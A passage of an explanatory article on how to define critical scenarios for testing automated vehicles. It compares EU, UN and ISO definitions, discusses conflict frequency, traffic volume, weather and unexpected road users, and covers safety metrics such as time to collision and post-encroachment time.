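# How to define a critical driving scenario for testing automated vehicles: conflict frequency, traffic volume, weather and unexpected road users

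## Why tests concentrate on critical scenarios

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, with no human supervisor. Those conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather, traffic and times of day for which its developers designed it. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe a fairly modest ODD for an urban shuttle in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report for a French project on approving automated transport. This ODD covers narrow city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h (in practice perhaps 20 km/h on open roads), free-flowing and congested traffic, light and heavy rain, and day and night. For one trial, the project left out roundabouts and U-turns because the test track had no room for them.

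Even a small operational design domain (ODD) contains a practically unlimited number of situations, nearly all of them harmless. Testers therefore work with scenarios, which are sequences of traffic situations that they put the vehicle under test (the "ego vehicle") through. They single out a scenario as critical if it is likely to lead to harm or require emergency action, though official definitions of "critical" differ. Four criteria can guide the choice: how often road users nearly collide, how much traffic there is, how bad the weather is, and whether other road users unexpectedly cross the vehicle's path.

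### What ordinary driving can and cannot show

The obvious way to test an ADS is to let it drive in normal traffic and count what goes wrong. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, how long that would take. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, so that the chance of a clean mile is R = 1 − F. The chance of n clean miles in a row is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is no worse than F, testers need enough clean miles to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − C, which gives

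n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, testers would have to drive them at least 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If deaths do occur, testers would need to observe about 96 of them to estimate the rate to within 20%. That would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

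Lesser harms are much easier to measure. Police and other records show 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate the formula gives only about four million miles without an injury. Fleets passed that distance long ago. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers on the same streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

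Testers can now learn something useful about injuries from road mileage, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical finding on fatal crashes alone. The strong version of the 2016 argument, that testers can learn nothing useful about safety from mileage, therefore holds only for deaths. Kalra and Paddock never made that argument about injuries.

Three other limits would remain even with more miles. First, the evidence arrives after release and pools many versions of the software, so Waymo judges each new version by other methods before letting it carry passengers. Second, the evidence covers only the places where the cars drive, and none of the cities behind these figures has appreciable snow. Third, a good ADS produces very few failures to study. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for the human benchmark. Over 271 million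 miles that comes to about three crashes, which is a very good record but gives engineers little evidence for finding the remaining faults.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this last problem mathematically. They write about training neural networks, but their reasoning also applies to testing. They divide driving data into dangerous and ordinary moments, and assume that the ordinary ones contribute nothing on average to what a developer wants to estimate. The ordinary moments still add noise. If dangerous moments make up a share ρ of the data, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from the dangerous part alone. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. The result also assumes that the size of the noise is unrelated to whether a moment is dangerous, and Liu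 and Feng acknowledge that both assumptions serve mainly to simplify the theory. The direction of the effect depends little on them. The variety of dangerous situations adds to the difficulty, since danger can come from any of a vast number of combinations of weather, road layout and human behaviour, each of them rare.

### One left turn at three levels of detail

Testers can construct dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. To do so, they have to describe the same situation in words for people and in numbers for machines. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of description that have since become standard vocabulary.

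A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, with an agreed vocabulary, that experts can discuss and vary. For example: an automated car turns left across oncoming traffic at a junction without signals, while pedestrians cross the side street it is about to enter. (Traffic here drives on the right.)

A logical scenario expresses those words as parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range. The figures below are invented but plausible for a town.

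| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the oncoming car | 30–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Its distance from the ego vehicle's path when the turn begins | 20–100 m | 45 m |
| Walking speed of the pedestrian | 0.8–2.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Pedestrian's distance from the ego vehicle's path when the turn begins | 0–10 m | 4 m |
| Rainfall | 0–20 mm/h | 5 mm/h |

In the concrete case, the oncoming car needs about 3.2 seconds to reach the ego vehicle's path, and the pedestrian about 2.9. If the ego vehicle turns without waiting, it may have to stop for the pedestrian while its rear is still in the oncoming lane. If the oncoming car starts 100 m away instead, it needs more than seven seconds, which removes most of the danger. A single logical scenario therefore contains both trivial and dangerous cases, so "left turn at a junction" is too broad to classify as critical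 or uncritical.

It also contains too many cases to run them all carefully. Ten values for each of the five parameters make 100,000 concrete scenarios, and a sixth parameter, such as the angle of the sun, makes a million. Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include not only parameter ranges but also a probability distribution for each parameter and conditions that link parameters, such as lane width and curve radius. The distributions help show exposure, which is how often a vehicle meets a situation per hour, per kilometre or per encounter. Without them, a tester may know that a combination is dangerous but not whether a taxi will meet it every week or once in its working life.

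A concrete scenario needs criteria for passing and failing before it becomes a test case. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes this definition from the international standard on the safety of intended functions. The tester also controls only part of the scenario. In the left turn, the tester controls the oncoming car and the pedestrian, but not the ego vehicle's path, which is what is being tested. This is one reason the word "concrete" causes some confusion. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete down to the trajectories from those that are concrete only in their attributes.

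Human drivers' crashes make intersections a sensible place to look for critical scenarios, but they apparently predict poorly where an ADS will crash. In Waymo's data, humans driving the same distance would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, by far the largest group. The next largest was front-to-rear crashes, with 169. Waymo's own cars were in 15 intersection crashes and 88 front-to-rear crashes, regardless of fault.

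### What a diet of hard cases leaves out

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) accept that driving on public roads covers rare incidents badly and that testers need critical scenarios, but they criticize the many methods that simply push other road users towards the ego vehicle until it crashes. If a simulated car cuts in too close for any brakes to prevent a collision, the crash shows nothing about the ADS, and failing the vehicle is what they call a false rejection. Testers can also make the opposite mistake of passing a reckless ADS. A careful ADS and a reckless one will both pass a test in which the ego vehicle meets a green light and can drive through without changing speed.

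Their deeper objection is to an assumption that makes critical scenarios attractive, that a vehicle which handles a hard case will also handle easier ones. In the left turn, an ADS may safely decide to wait when the oncoming car is 45 m away, but may decide to go and misjudge the gap when the car is 70 m away, which should be an easier case. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked this consistency or a related one, that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre from its starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. The eight are not the systems now carrying paying passengers, so the result is weak evidence of how common the fault is in commercial fleets. Still, testers can't take consistency for granted, and they need cases on both sides of whatever threshold they set for "critical".

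Scenario tests also tend to be short. Liu and Feng point out that many existing methods can handle only brief segments with a few moving road users, so they miss dangers that build up over longer drives.

Regulators have responded by asking for several kinds of evidence. According to Régnier and colleagues, the European Union's 2022 regulation on type approval has separate requirements for driving in nominal scenarios, in critical scenarios that call for emergency operation, and in scenarios where something on the vehicle has failed. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for automated driving systems, with a shared method of validation. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for one of these rules requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track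 and real-world testing, to document a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), and to keep monitoring vehicles after they go into service. Critical scenarios are the part of that programme where somebody has to decide which scenarios to include.

### Counting conflicts instead of crashes

Road-safety engineers faced the shortage of crashes long before there was an ADS to test. A junction may go years without a serious collision, so an engineer who has just changed its layout can't quickly learn whether the change helped, and people may get hurt while the data accumulate. Engineers began to count traffic conflicts instead. A traffic conflict is an event in which road users would collide unless at least one of them brakes, speeds up or steers away. For example, a conflict occurs if the ego vehicle stops for the pedestrian while its rear is in the oncoming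 lane, and the oncoming driver has to brake hard to avoid hitting it. Such events go unreported, but an observer or a camera can record them, along with how many seconds or metres remained before a collision.

Conflicts are far more common than crashes, so a few days of observation may yield enough of them to compare two junctions. This method assumes that whatever makes conflicts more frequent or more severe also makes crashes more frequent. Some critics have argued that the link is weak or varies from site to site. The counts also relied on human observers, who did not always agree on what they had seen.

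*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists measures taken from near-collisions among the ways around the mileage problem for automated vehicles, along with simulation and road tests limited to safety-critical scenarios. In the 2022 preprint of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng warn against building the set of dangerous events from crashes alone, because a developer needs the cases in which the vehicle avoided a crash as well as those in which it didn't. A count of everyday conflicts will consist mostly of mild ones, however, and the 2017 paper observes that the rarest events are often the ones that should decide whether a vehicle is ready for release.

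### Four criteria, and what they describe

Conflicts, traffic volume, weather and unexpected behaviour are different kinds of thing, though they often appear together in lists of what makes driving hard. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, sets out a chain of causes that helps show where each one fits.

Suppose the ego vehicle's cameras are poor at detecting dark cars in heavy rain. The weakness is there on dry days too, but it causes errors only in heavy rain, a circumstance that Zhang and colleagues call a triggering condition. Even then, the software that tracks objects from one frame to the next can often fill a short gap in detection. If it doesn't, the ego vehicle starts its turn with no record of an oncoming dark car, which is a hazard. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the traffic at that moment, such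 as whether the oncoming car is 45 m or 300 m away.

Weather and traffic volume, the number of vehicles passing a point per hour, are both conditions. Weather lasts for minutes or hours. It degrades the sensors at the start of the chain of events and lengthens braking distances near the end. Traffic volume affects risk mainly through exposure, because a turning vehicle meets an oncoming car at an awkward distance more often on a busy road. Neither condition is dangerous by itself. Heavy rain on an empty road threatens nobody else, and a dense queue at walking pace may be safer than a half-empty road at 60 km/h.

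A conflict is an event with a time, a place and participants, so testers can count it. Of the four factors, it is the closest to the harm that testers care about, and it often results from traffic volume, weather or unexpected road users. A tester who awards points for both heavy traffic and frequent conflicts may therefore be counting the same thing twice.

Whether a road user's action is unexpected depends on the prediction it is compared with. When the pedestrian at the side street walks along the pavement and turns towards the kerb, an ADS that has tracked her may assign a high probability to her crossing. If a parked van hides her until the last moment, the same steps are unexpected. Before testers can measure unexpectedness, they have to specify which prediction they are using: that of the ADS under test, that of a model of a competent human driver, or one based on statistics about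 what pedestrians usually do at such places.

Testers also have to say how much unexpected behaviour an automated driving system (ADS) should handle. Zhang and colleagues hold that it should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and that its operational design domain (ODD) should cover all the behaviour it is meant to tolerate. Any other behaviour takes the vehicle outside its ODD. But they know of no method for defining an ODD completely, so the boundary stays vague. If a pedestrian suddenly runs out from behind a van and the ego vehicle hits her, one tester may record an ADS failure and another a situation the ADS was not designed for.

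## Deciding what the word critical has to do

An approval authority, a developer and a risk analyst can call the same left turn critical and mean different things. The authority wants to know whether an ADS passes a test that every manufacturer's ADS has to pass. The developer is looking for the speeds and distances at which one version of the software makes a mistake. The analyst wants to know how many people a fleet will injure in a year. A definition that works for one may be useless to another, so testers should settle the purpose before choosing thresholds.

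For approval, two people who apply the definition to the same scenario should reach the same answer before the ego vehicle moves. Otherwise manufacturers can't know what their vehicles will face, and the authority can't compare the vehicles fairly. A developer looking for faults doesn't need to meet either requirement. If the ADS misjudges the left turn when the oncoming car is 70 m away, the developer should test gaps around 70 m, regardless of how often they occur. After the next software update, the weak spot may be somewhere else.

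Estimating risk is the most demanding use, because the estimate misses any harm in scenarios that the definition leaves out. The analyst needs to know how often each selected scenario occurs and to have some reason to think that the rest contribute little. The targets are also very small. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU rules for approving an ADS, suggests in a footnote 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet, that is one death in 250 million miles, a little over a third of the rate for American drivers. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the Commission's guide to the rules, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the figure is only an example and that a manufacturer may justify a different measure.

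### The European definition, clause by clause

The EU regulation separates critical scenarios from failure scenarios and from nominal scenarios, in which the ADS drives normally. Article 2(20) describes critical scenarios as related to "edge-cases" and "operational insufficiencies", and as leading to emergency operation of the ADS. Each part of this description leaves some decisions to the tester.

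The European Commission's regulation gives "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence" as an example of edge cases. The phrase follows "e.g.", so read literally, an edge case need not be rare. An appendix on deriving scenarios supports that reading, because it lets manufacturers start from a nominal scenario and push its parameters to extreme values, such as a very fast pedestrian or a very late lane change. Most readers will probably still treat rarity as the defining feature, but the regulation gives no figure for how rare a condition must be and no unit for measuring rarity.

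A tester who uses rarity as a criterion has to specify whether it means rare per hour, per kilometre or per left turn, and for how many vehicles. A single shuttle covering 200 km a day would meet an event that occurs once in a million miles about once in 22 years. Waymo's fleet would have met the same event about 270 times in the driverless miles it had covered by mid-2026.

The regulation does not define "operational insufficiencies", but the neighbouring definition of operational safety gives a good idea of what the Commission meant. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a missed detection, fog, shadows or a foreseeable mistake by another road user. Article 2(20) itself mentions heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras. These conditions need not be rare, since low sun can dazzle a camera on any clear evening on a street that runs west.

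The final clause, about emergency operation, could grammatically apply to everything in the definition or only to "miscommunication", the last item in the list. The first reading is correct, because the appendix states that critical scenarios correspond to emergency operation. The regulation defines emergency operation as operation in response to events that need prompt action to limit harm to people or property. If the ego vehicle drives slowly through heavy rain without incident, the scenario is therefore not critical, even though the definition mentions heavy rain.

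The performance requirements add a further difficulty because the ADS must cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its ODD. An event can be both foreseeable and rare, like a sofa falling off a lorry, but rarer events are generally harder to foresee. The manufacturer has to decide how improbable an event can become before nobody could reasonably foresee it. The appendix gives limited guidance on this. Parameter values for critical scenarios should cover what is foreseeable, and manufacturers shouldn't limit themselves to values in existing databases.

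The critical scenarios listed in the regulation are much more ordinary than its definition suggests. They include a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, a vehicle that cuts in, and a pedestrian or cyclist who crosses in front of the ego vehicle. Numerical legal limits determine which of these collisions the ADS must avoid. City drivers see cut-ins and crossing pedestrians every day, so the list fits "critical" in the sense of requiring quick action much better than in the sense of exceptionally improbable. Since these are the scenarios with numerical limits, the need for quick action is the better guide to how the regulation works in practice.

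In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) rewrote three other definitions in Article 2 but left the one for critical scenarios unchanged. It also added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space at no more than 30 km/h. Under the heading of critical scenarios, the annex requires the car to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path in the direction of travel. In one of the prescribed tests, an object crosses in front of the car so as to create a high risk of collision. People often step out between parked cars, so here too the Commission chose a scenario because it is dangerous, not because it is rare.

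Manufacturers get little further help with the wording. Ciuffo and colleagues offer no guidance on the paragraph that sets the performance requirements for critical scenarios, although they devote an appendix to generating scenarios and covering the ODD. A manufacturer applying for approval has to describe how it selected its nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and in practice it has to defend its reading of Article 2(20) in that description.

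### The earlier United Nations guidance

The United Nations guidance that preceded the 2026 rules, the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM), has a shorter definition that doesn't mention probability. As Régnier and colleagues quote it, a scenario is critical if the ADS must perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or soften a potential collision, or react to a system failure. All other scenarios are nominal. A failed brake sensor on an empty road therefore makes a scenario critical under NATM, while the EU regulation puts it in the separate failure category.

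NATM also has a category for "complex" scenarios, which involve a large number of other road users, unlikely road infrastructure, or abnormal geographic or environmental conditions. Two of the four criteria, traffic volume and bad weather, fit more naturally in this category than under "critical". If the ego vehicle waits at a junction for three minutes in a snowstorm while a hundred cars go by, the scenario is complex but requires no emergency manoeuvre. A tester who follows NATM can use traffic and weather to look for critical scenarios, but can't treat either as enough to make a scenario critical.

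Régnier and colleagues consider the EU definitions more precise, and they are when it comes to separating critical scenarios from failure scenarios. But the NATM definition seems easier to apply when deciding whether a particular left turn is critical, because it requires answering only one question about what the ADS needs to do.

The word "needs" matters because an ADS can need an emergency manoeuvre and not perform one, for example if it overlooks the pedestrian in the side street and drives on. The EU regulation requires an ADS to record the start and end of every emergency operation, but a count of critical scenarios based on those records would miss this pedestrian. The count would also be low for an ADS that slows down early whenever a pedestrian walks towards the kerb, which is the anticipatory behaviour that the regulation requires in normal driving. Because a short list of emergencies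 can come from a very good ADS or from one that doesn't notice danger, testers need an outside record of what happened, such as footage from a camera at the junction.

### What the 2026 rules add

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the global rules as two parallel texts for different legal systems, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185. Countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, use the Global Technical Regulation. Each country then starts its own process for bringing all or part of a global regulation into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

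Regulation 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's approvals, has not yet taken effect. It was expected to enter into force in about a month, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, sets a longer timetable. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

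Both texts give the manufacturer more choice of scenarios than a conventional vehicle regulation would. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, includes session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In them, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explains that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. According to UN News, the general standard is that the ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

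The accompanying guidance still divides scenarios into types. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations, using the EU's three headings rather than NATM's two. It was revised in September, and according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum could adopt it in March 2027.

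Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the scenarios for these tests depend on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. An authority might therefore test the left turn across traffic on one vehicle but not on another whose route has only right turns. This is sensible, but it means that two approved vehicles may have passed quite different sets of critical scenarios.

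The UN drafts also use "critical" in a different sense, in the term "critical occurrence", which means an event that a manufacturer may have to report after its vehicles have gone into service. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, complained in its comments on the draft that this term and the related "significant occurrence" rest on subjective thresholds. An injury threshold based on medical attention could include somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. A damage threshold based on towing could include a car that can't drive because a gentle bump broke a sensor. These examples are fair, although the industry has an interest in reporting less. They also show why testers shouldn't build a list of critical scenarios from reported occurrences alone. The reporting thresholds are based on what happened to people and vehicles, which indicates little about how difficult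 the driving was.

There is some doubt about who can take part in a critical scenario. In May 2026 the UN's experts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals among "other road users". UNECE records that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but that some experts questioned whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision. Under the EU definition, whether an animal counts depends on the animal, because emergency operation concerns harm to people or property. A deer in the road clearly qualifies, but a hedgehog probably doesn't unless the ego vehicle endangers somebody else by swerving to avoid it.

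### Sorting scenarios by cause

ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for evaluating ADS safety through scenarios, instead treats a scenario as critical if it contains at least one risk factor, meaning something that makes harm more likely. It then sorts critical scenarios by whether the risk comes from traffic, perception or vehicle control. Japan's car manufacturers use the same division in their industry framework for safety evaluation, and Japanese experts led the work on the standard.

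The division follows the tasks of an ADS, which has to perceive its surroundings, decide what to do about other road users, and make the vehicle carry out the decision. In the left turn, an oncoming car that arrives sooner than usual is a traffic-related cause. Spray that hides a dark car from the cameras and a parked van that hides the pedestrian are perception-related causes. A wet road that keeps the ego vehicle from stopping as quickly as planned is a vehicle-control cause. The standard applies to motorways and similar roads, where nobody turns left across oncoming traffic, but the same kinds of cause occur in towns.

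This division is useful for the four criteria because it separates two effects of weather. Rain can blind a sensor or lengthen the braking distance, and these effects call for different tests. A single "bad weather" score would hide the difference. Unexpected behaviour belongs with the traffic causes. The scheme has no separate category for traffic volume or conflict frequency.

A definition based on causes is practical for approval because a tester can apply it without running the ADS and can check the list of causes for gaps. But almost any street contains some risk factor, such as a car in the next lane, so the definition needs thresholds to exclude ordinary scenarios. It also encourages testers to examine one cause at a time. The ADS might handle the oncoming dark car, the rain and the hidden pedestrian separately but fail when they occur together.

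### Frequent conflicts and very rare events

Two testers selecting scenarios from the same streets would choose almost entirely different ones if one strictly applied high conflict frequency and the other the EU's "exceptionally low probability". The first would select common situations at the junctions where road users most often get in each other's way, while the second, taking the EU's phrase literally, would look for situations that hardly ever occur.

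The table applies three definitions to variations on the left turn, using invented frequencies. For the EU regulation, it follows the literal wording of Article 2(20), including its reference to rarity.

| What happens | High conflict frequency | NATM | EU regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At a busy junction on a dry day, the ego vehicle turns when the oncoming car is 45 m away, then stops gently for the pedestrian with its rear in the oncoming lane. The other driver brakes hard. Similar events happen several times a week. | Selected | Doubtful, because the other driver makes the emergency manoeuvre | Not critical, but the turn breaks a rule for ordinary driving |
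| The same junction and the same starting positions, but the ego vehicle waits. | Not selected | Not critical | Not critical |
| At a quiet junction, low sun hides the oncoming car from the cameras. The ADS detects it late and brakes hard. This happens once in several years. | Not selected | Critical | Critical |
| A brake sensor fails during the turn on an empty road, and the ADS stops the vehicle. | Not selected | Critical | Failure scenario |

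The turn at the busy junction is the awkward one. It is plainly dangerous, yet the EU definition doesn't cover it, because the event is common, the sensors have worked, and the ADS has made no emergency manoeuvre. The danger appears elsewhere in the regulation, in a rule for turning on dry roads. Oncoming traffic with right of way should not have to slow down at all. If dense traffic justifies a smaller gap, the ADS may take one, but the oncoming car's time to collision (TTC), here the time it needs to reach the crossing point at its present speed, must never fall below the time its driver would need to react and stop. The regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s². For a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the minimum is

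1.5 + 13.9 / (2 × 3) ≈ 3.8 seconds,

which corresponds to a distance of 53 m. A car 45 m away is only 3.2 seconds from the crossing point, so the ADS breaks the rule as soon as it pulls out. In fact it needs a much larger gap. If the ego vehicle takes three seconds to clear the crossing point, the oncoming car has to be about 95 m away at the start.

Under the EU regulation, this event therefore counts as bad driving in a nominal scenario. An authority that checks both nominal and critical requirements will catch it, but a tester who uses only the definition of "critical", perhaps to build a test catalogue for another purpose, will leave out one of the most common ways a left turn goes wrong.

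When the ego vehicle waits, the oncoming car and the pedestrian behave exactly as before, and only the ADS's decision changes. If testers define a critical scenario by the resulting conflict or emergency manoeuvre, they can't label it until they know how the ADS will behave. For approval, it is better to label the starting conditions, here an oncoming car 3.2 seconds away and a pedestrian about to cross. An ADS that waits and an ADS that goes have then faced the same test, and the one that waits has passed it.

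A good reason to choose common situations is that an ADS will meet them every day, so even a slight tendency to misjudge them will cause harm many times over. A reason to choose rare ones is that developers have usually dealt with the common situations already, and the worst remaining faults may appear only in combinations nobody has recorded. But the list of rare events has no natural end, because a tester can always make a scenario rarer by adding another condition. At some point, the added conditions make the scenario rarer without making the driving harder.

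A strict rarity rule would stop counting a scenario as critical once it became common. Suppose electric scooters become popular in a town, and a rider speeding across the junction changes from a yearly event to a daily one. The manoeuvre would be as dangerous as before, and the ADS would face it far more often. Conflict frequency has the opposite problem. If most traffic moved to a new bypass, the old junction would no longer count as critical, even though the few drivers who still used it might be going faster.

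Both rules have this trouble because they use exposure to decide what counts as critical. How often a scenario happens (exposure) is separate from how hard it is to handle (challenge), and some researchers score scenarios by multiplying the two. Of the three purposes, only risk estimation needs the exposure figure. For approval, it seems better to define "critical" by the danger in the starting conditions, then use frequency to decide how many tests each type of scenario should get. A developer looking for faults can ignore frequency until there are faults to prioritize.

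### The French objection to a clean split

Régnier and colleagues tried to apply the official categories in PRISSMA, the French project behind the urban shuttle trial, and concluded that a clean division into nominal and critical was "rather simplistic". They objected partly because a scenario can begin as nominal and become critical. When the pedestrian walks along the pavement, turns and steps out, there is no obvious moment at which the label should change.

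Régnier and colleagues argue that how critical a scenario is inevitably depends on the function under test. An oncoming car in heavy rain is a serious challenge for a function that relies on cameras, but may be much less of one for a function that also uses radar. Manufacturers also design vehicles to operate in a reduced mode, for example at lower speed when a sensor gets dirty. The project calls this "nominal on degraded conditions", and it doesn't fit well into either the nominal or the critical category. Near misses and edge cases that involve no real danger don't fit well either. People also disagree about mild cases, which causes trouble when they have to label thousands of recordings to train or test an AI component.

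A drive in heavy rain can be a nominal, critical or failure scenario, depending on what the vehicle's designers intended. The EU regulation gives heavy rain as an example of what can make a scenario critical. The French project's urban shuttle had intense rain within its ODD, so for that shuttle the same drive could be entirely nominal. Régnier and colleagues also describe a shuttle that isn't supposed to run in heavy rain but gets caught in a shower, and they suggest treating that as a failure scenario.

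Régnier and colleagues propose a looser division between "nominal" and "non-nominal" scenarios, with critical scenarios and edge cases in the second group. They would let the boundary depend on each system's design and on an audit of that design. Another French approach, from the ministry's transport directorate (DGITM), avoids the boundary and groups scenarios by where they come from: the system's design, accident records, risk analysis, or driving experience. That is easier to do consistently, but a scenario's source doesn't show what the ADS ought to do in it.

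Even the critics keep something close to the official categories when they plan tests. For nominal scenarios, the French project recommends an audit and a light sample of tests. For degraded conditions, it recommends more detailed sampling to check that the vehicle changes modes properly. Critical scenarios get the closest attention, with systematic sampling where the ADS should avoid the accident but might not, and expert selection where it can only reduce the consequences. The project sees no use in testing scenarios where no ADS could do either. The critics therefore object mainly to fixing the labels in advance for every vehicle.

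The regulators keep the categories because they expect a different kind of response in each. The French ministry's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* creates three families of situations because the responses expected of the system "are not of the same nature". DGITM (2022) similarly calls for validation to demonstrate competence in normal operation, performance in avoiding accidents, and performance of the fallback strategies that take over when normal driving can't continue.

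Whether hard braking is a fault depends on the scenario. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the European Commission limits acceleration and braking in normal driving to 2.4 m/s². It assumes that the shuttle can brake at 6 m/s² to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist. If a component fails and the shuttle has to stop safely, it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 30 km/h, once the brakes have taken full effect, the shuttle needs about 14.5 m to stop at 2.4 m/s² and 5.8 m at 6 m/s². Stopping hard is therefore correct when a pedestrian is 10 m ahead, but with nobody there, the same stop may throw passengers to the floor, and a tester should record it as a fault.

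This is a strong argument for having categories, since without them a tester can't tell good braking from bad. But the categories don't have to be permanent properties of a scenario, and the French objection applies mainly to the idea that they are. An authority can set the same boundary for all shuttles, based on the pedestrian's distance and speed, as the EU regulation does for several of its emergency cases, and accept that the test will be easy for some designs. If the boundary moves with each design, a developer gets more informative tests, but two shuttles can both pass "critical" scenarios in which the pedestrian's distance and speed were different.

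## Measuring a conflict and setting its threshold

An authority that wants the same boundary for every vehicle has to define a near miss numerically. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) compares 43 measures of danger in traffic, many of them variations on time to collision (TTC), post-encroachment time (PET) and required deceleration. Each of these three fails to detect some near misses that another would catch.

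### Time to collision

In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission defines TTC as the time before a collision if neither road user changes speed, given the paths they are on. It then gives formulas for two simple cases. If the ego vehicle is following another vehicle,

TTC = gap / closing speed.

A 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 3.0 s. If somebody is crossing in front of the ego vehicle,

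TTC = distance to the other's line of travel / speed of the ego vehicle.

An ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m short of the line a pedestrian is walking along, has a time to collision (TTC) of 2.0 s. The formula doesn't include the pedestrian's speed, so the TTC is the same whether she will reach the vehicle's path in two seconds or in ten.

Researchers generally use a stricter definition. Westhofen and colleagues define TTC as the time until the two road users would be in the same place at the same moment, as predicted by a motion model. If the model predicts no such moment, TTC is infinite. A pedestrian who would arrive just after the ego vehicle has gone by therefore has an infinite TTC. Paths often cross at junctions, but two road users seldom arrive at exactly the same instant, so this definition misses many close calls there. The EU crossing formula errs the other way, giving low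 values for people who are in no danger. Two testers using different definitions can both report "TTC below 2 seconds" at the same junction but be describing different events.

TTC also fails to show the danger when two cars travel close together at the same speed. Two cars at 100 km/h with 2 m between them have a closing speed of zero, so their TTC is infinite. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap disappears in about 0.8 seconds, before most drivers behind would have touched the brake. Software has to treat such pairs separately. *hia-gat* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts on motorways, calculates TTC only when the follower is faster by more than half a foot per second. Time headway, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, handles this case much better. It is about 0.07 seconds in this example, and regulators in several countries use headway as a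 threshold for fines.

### Post-encroachment time

Allen, Shin and Cooper proposed PET in 1978. It applies to an area of road that two road users both pass through:

PET = time the second road user enters − time the first one leaves.

If a turning car clears the shared area at 4.0 s and the oncoming car arrives at 5.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Under the stricter definition, their TTC would be infinite if both kept a steady speed, because they were not on a collision course. PET can be calculated without prediction from two times that a camera can record.

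PET can't be known until the event is over, so an ADS can't use it to decide whether to brake. PET also doesn't account for speed, so a gap of 1.2 seconds counts the same at 20 km/h as at 80 km/h.

A more serious fault is that emergency braking can make an event look safe. If the turning car is slow and the oncoming driver brakes hard, reaching the shared area at 8.0 s instead of 5.2 s, the PET rises from 1.2 to 4.0 s. That value looks safe, but the event fits the definition of a conflict. A tester who relies on PET alone will find the cars that passed close to each other but miss some of those that had to stop.

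Some systems predict PET during the event. *PRISA* (2026), which monitors intersections with roadside lidar (laser ranging), forecasts each road user's movement for a limited time. If a conflict appears near the end of that time and the road user hasn't left the shared area by then, the system assigns a predicted PET of zero. A slow vehicle can therefore get the worst possible score because the forecast ended before it left the area.

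### Required deceleration

Required deceleration is how hard a vehicle must brake, on average, to avoid a collision. For a vehicle following another that keeps a steady speed,

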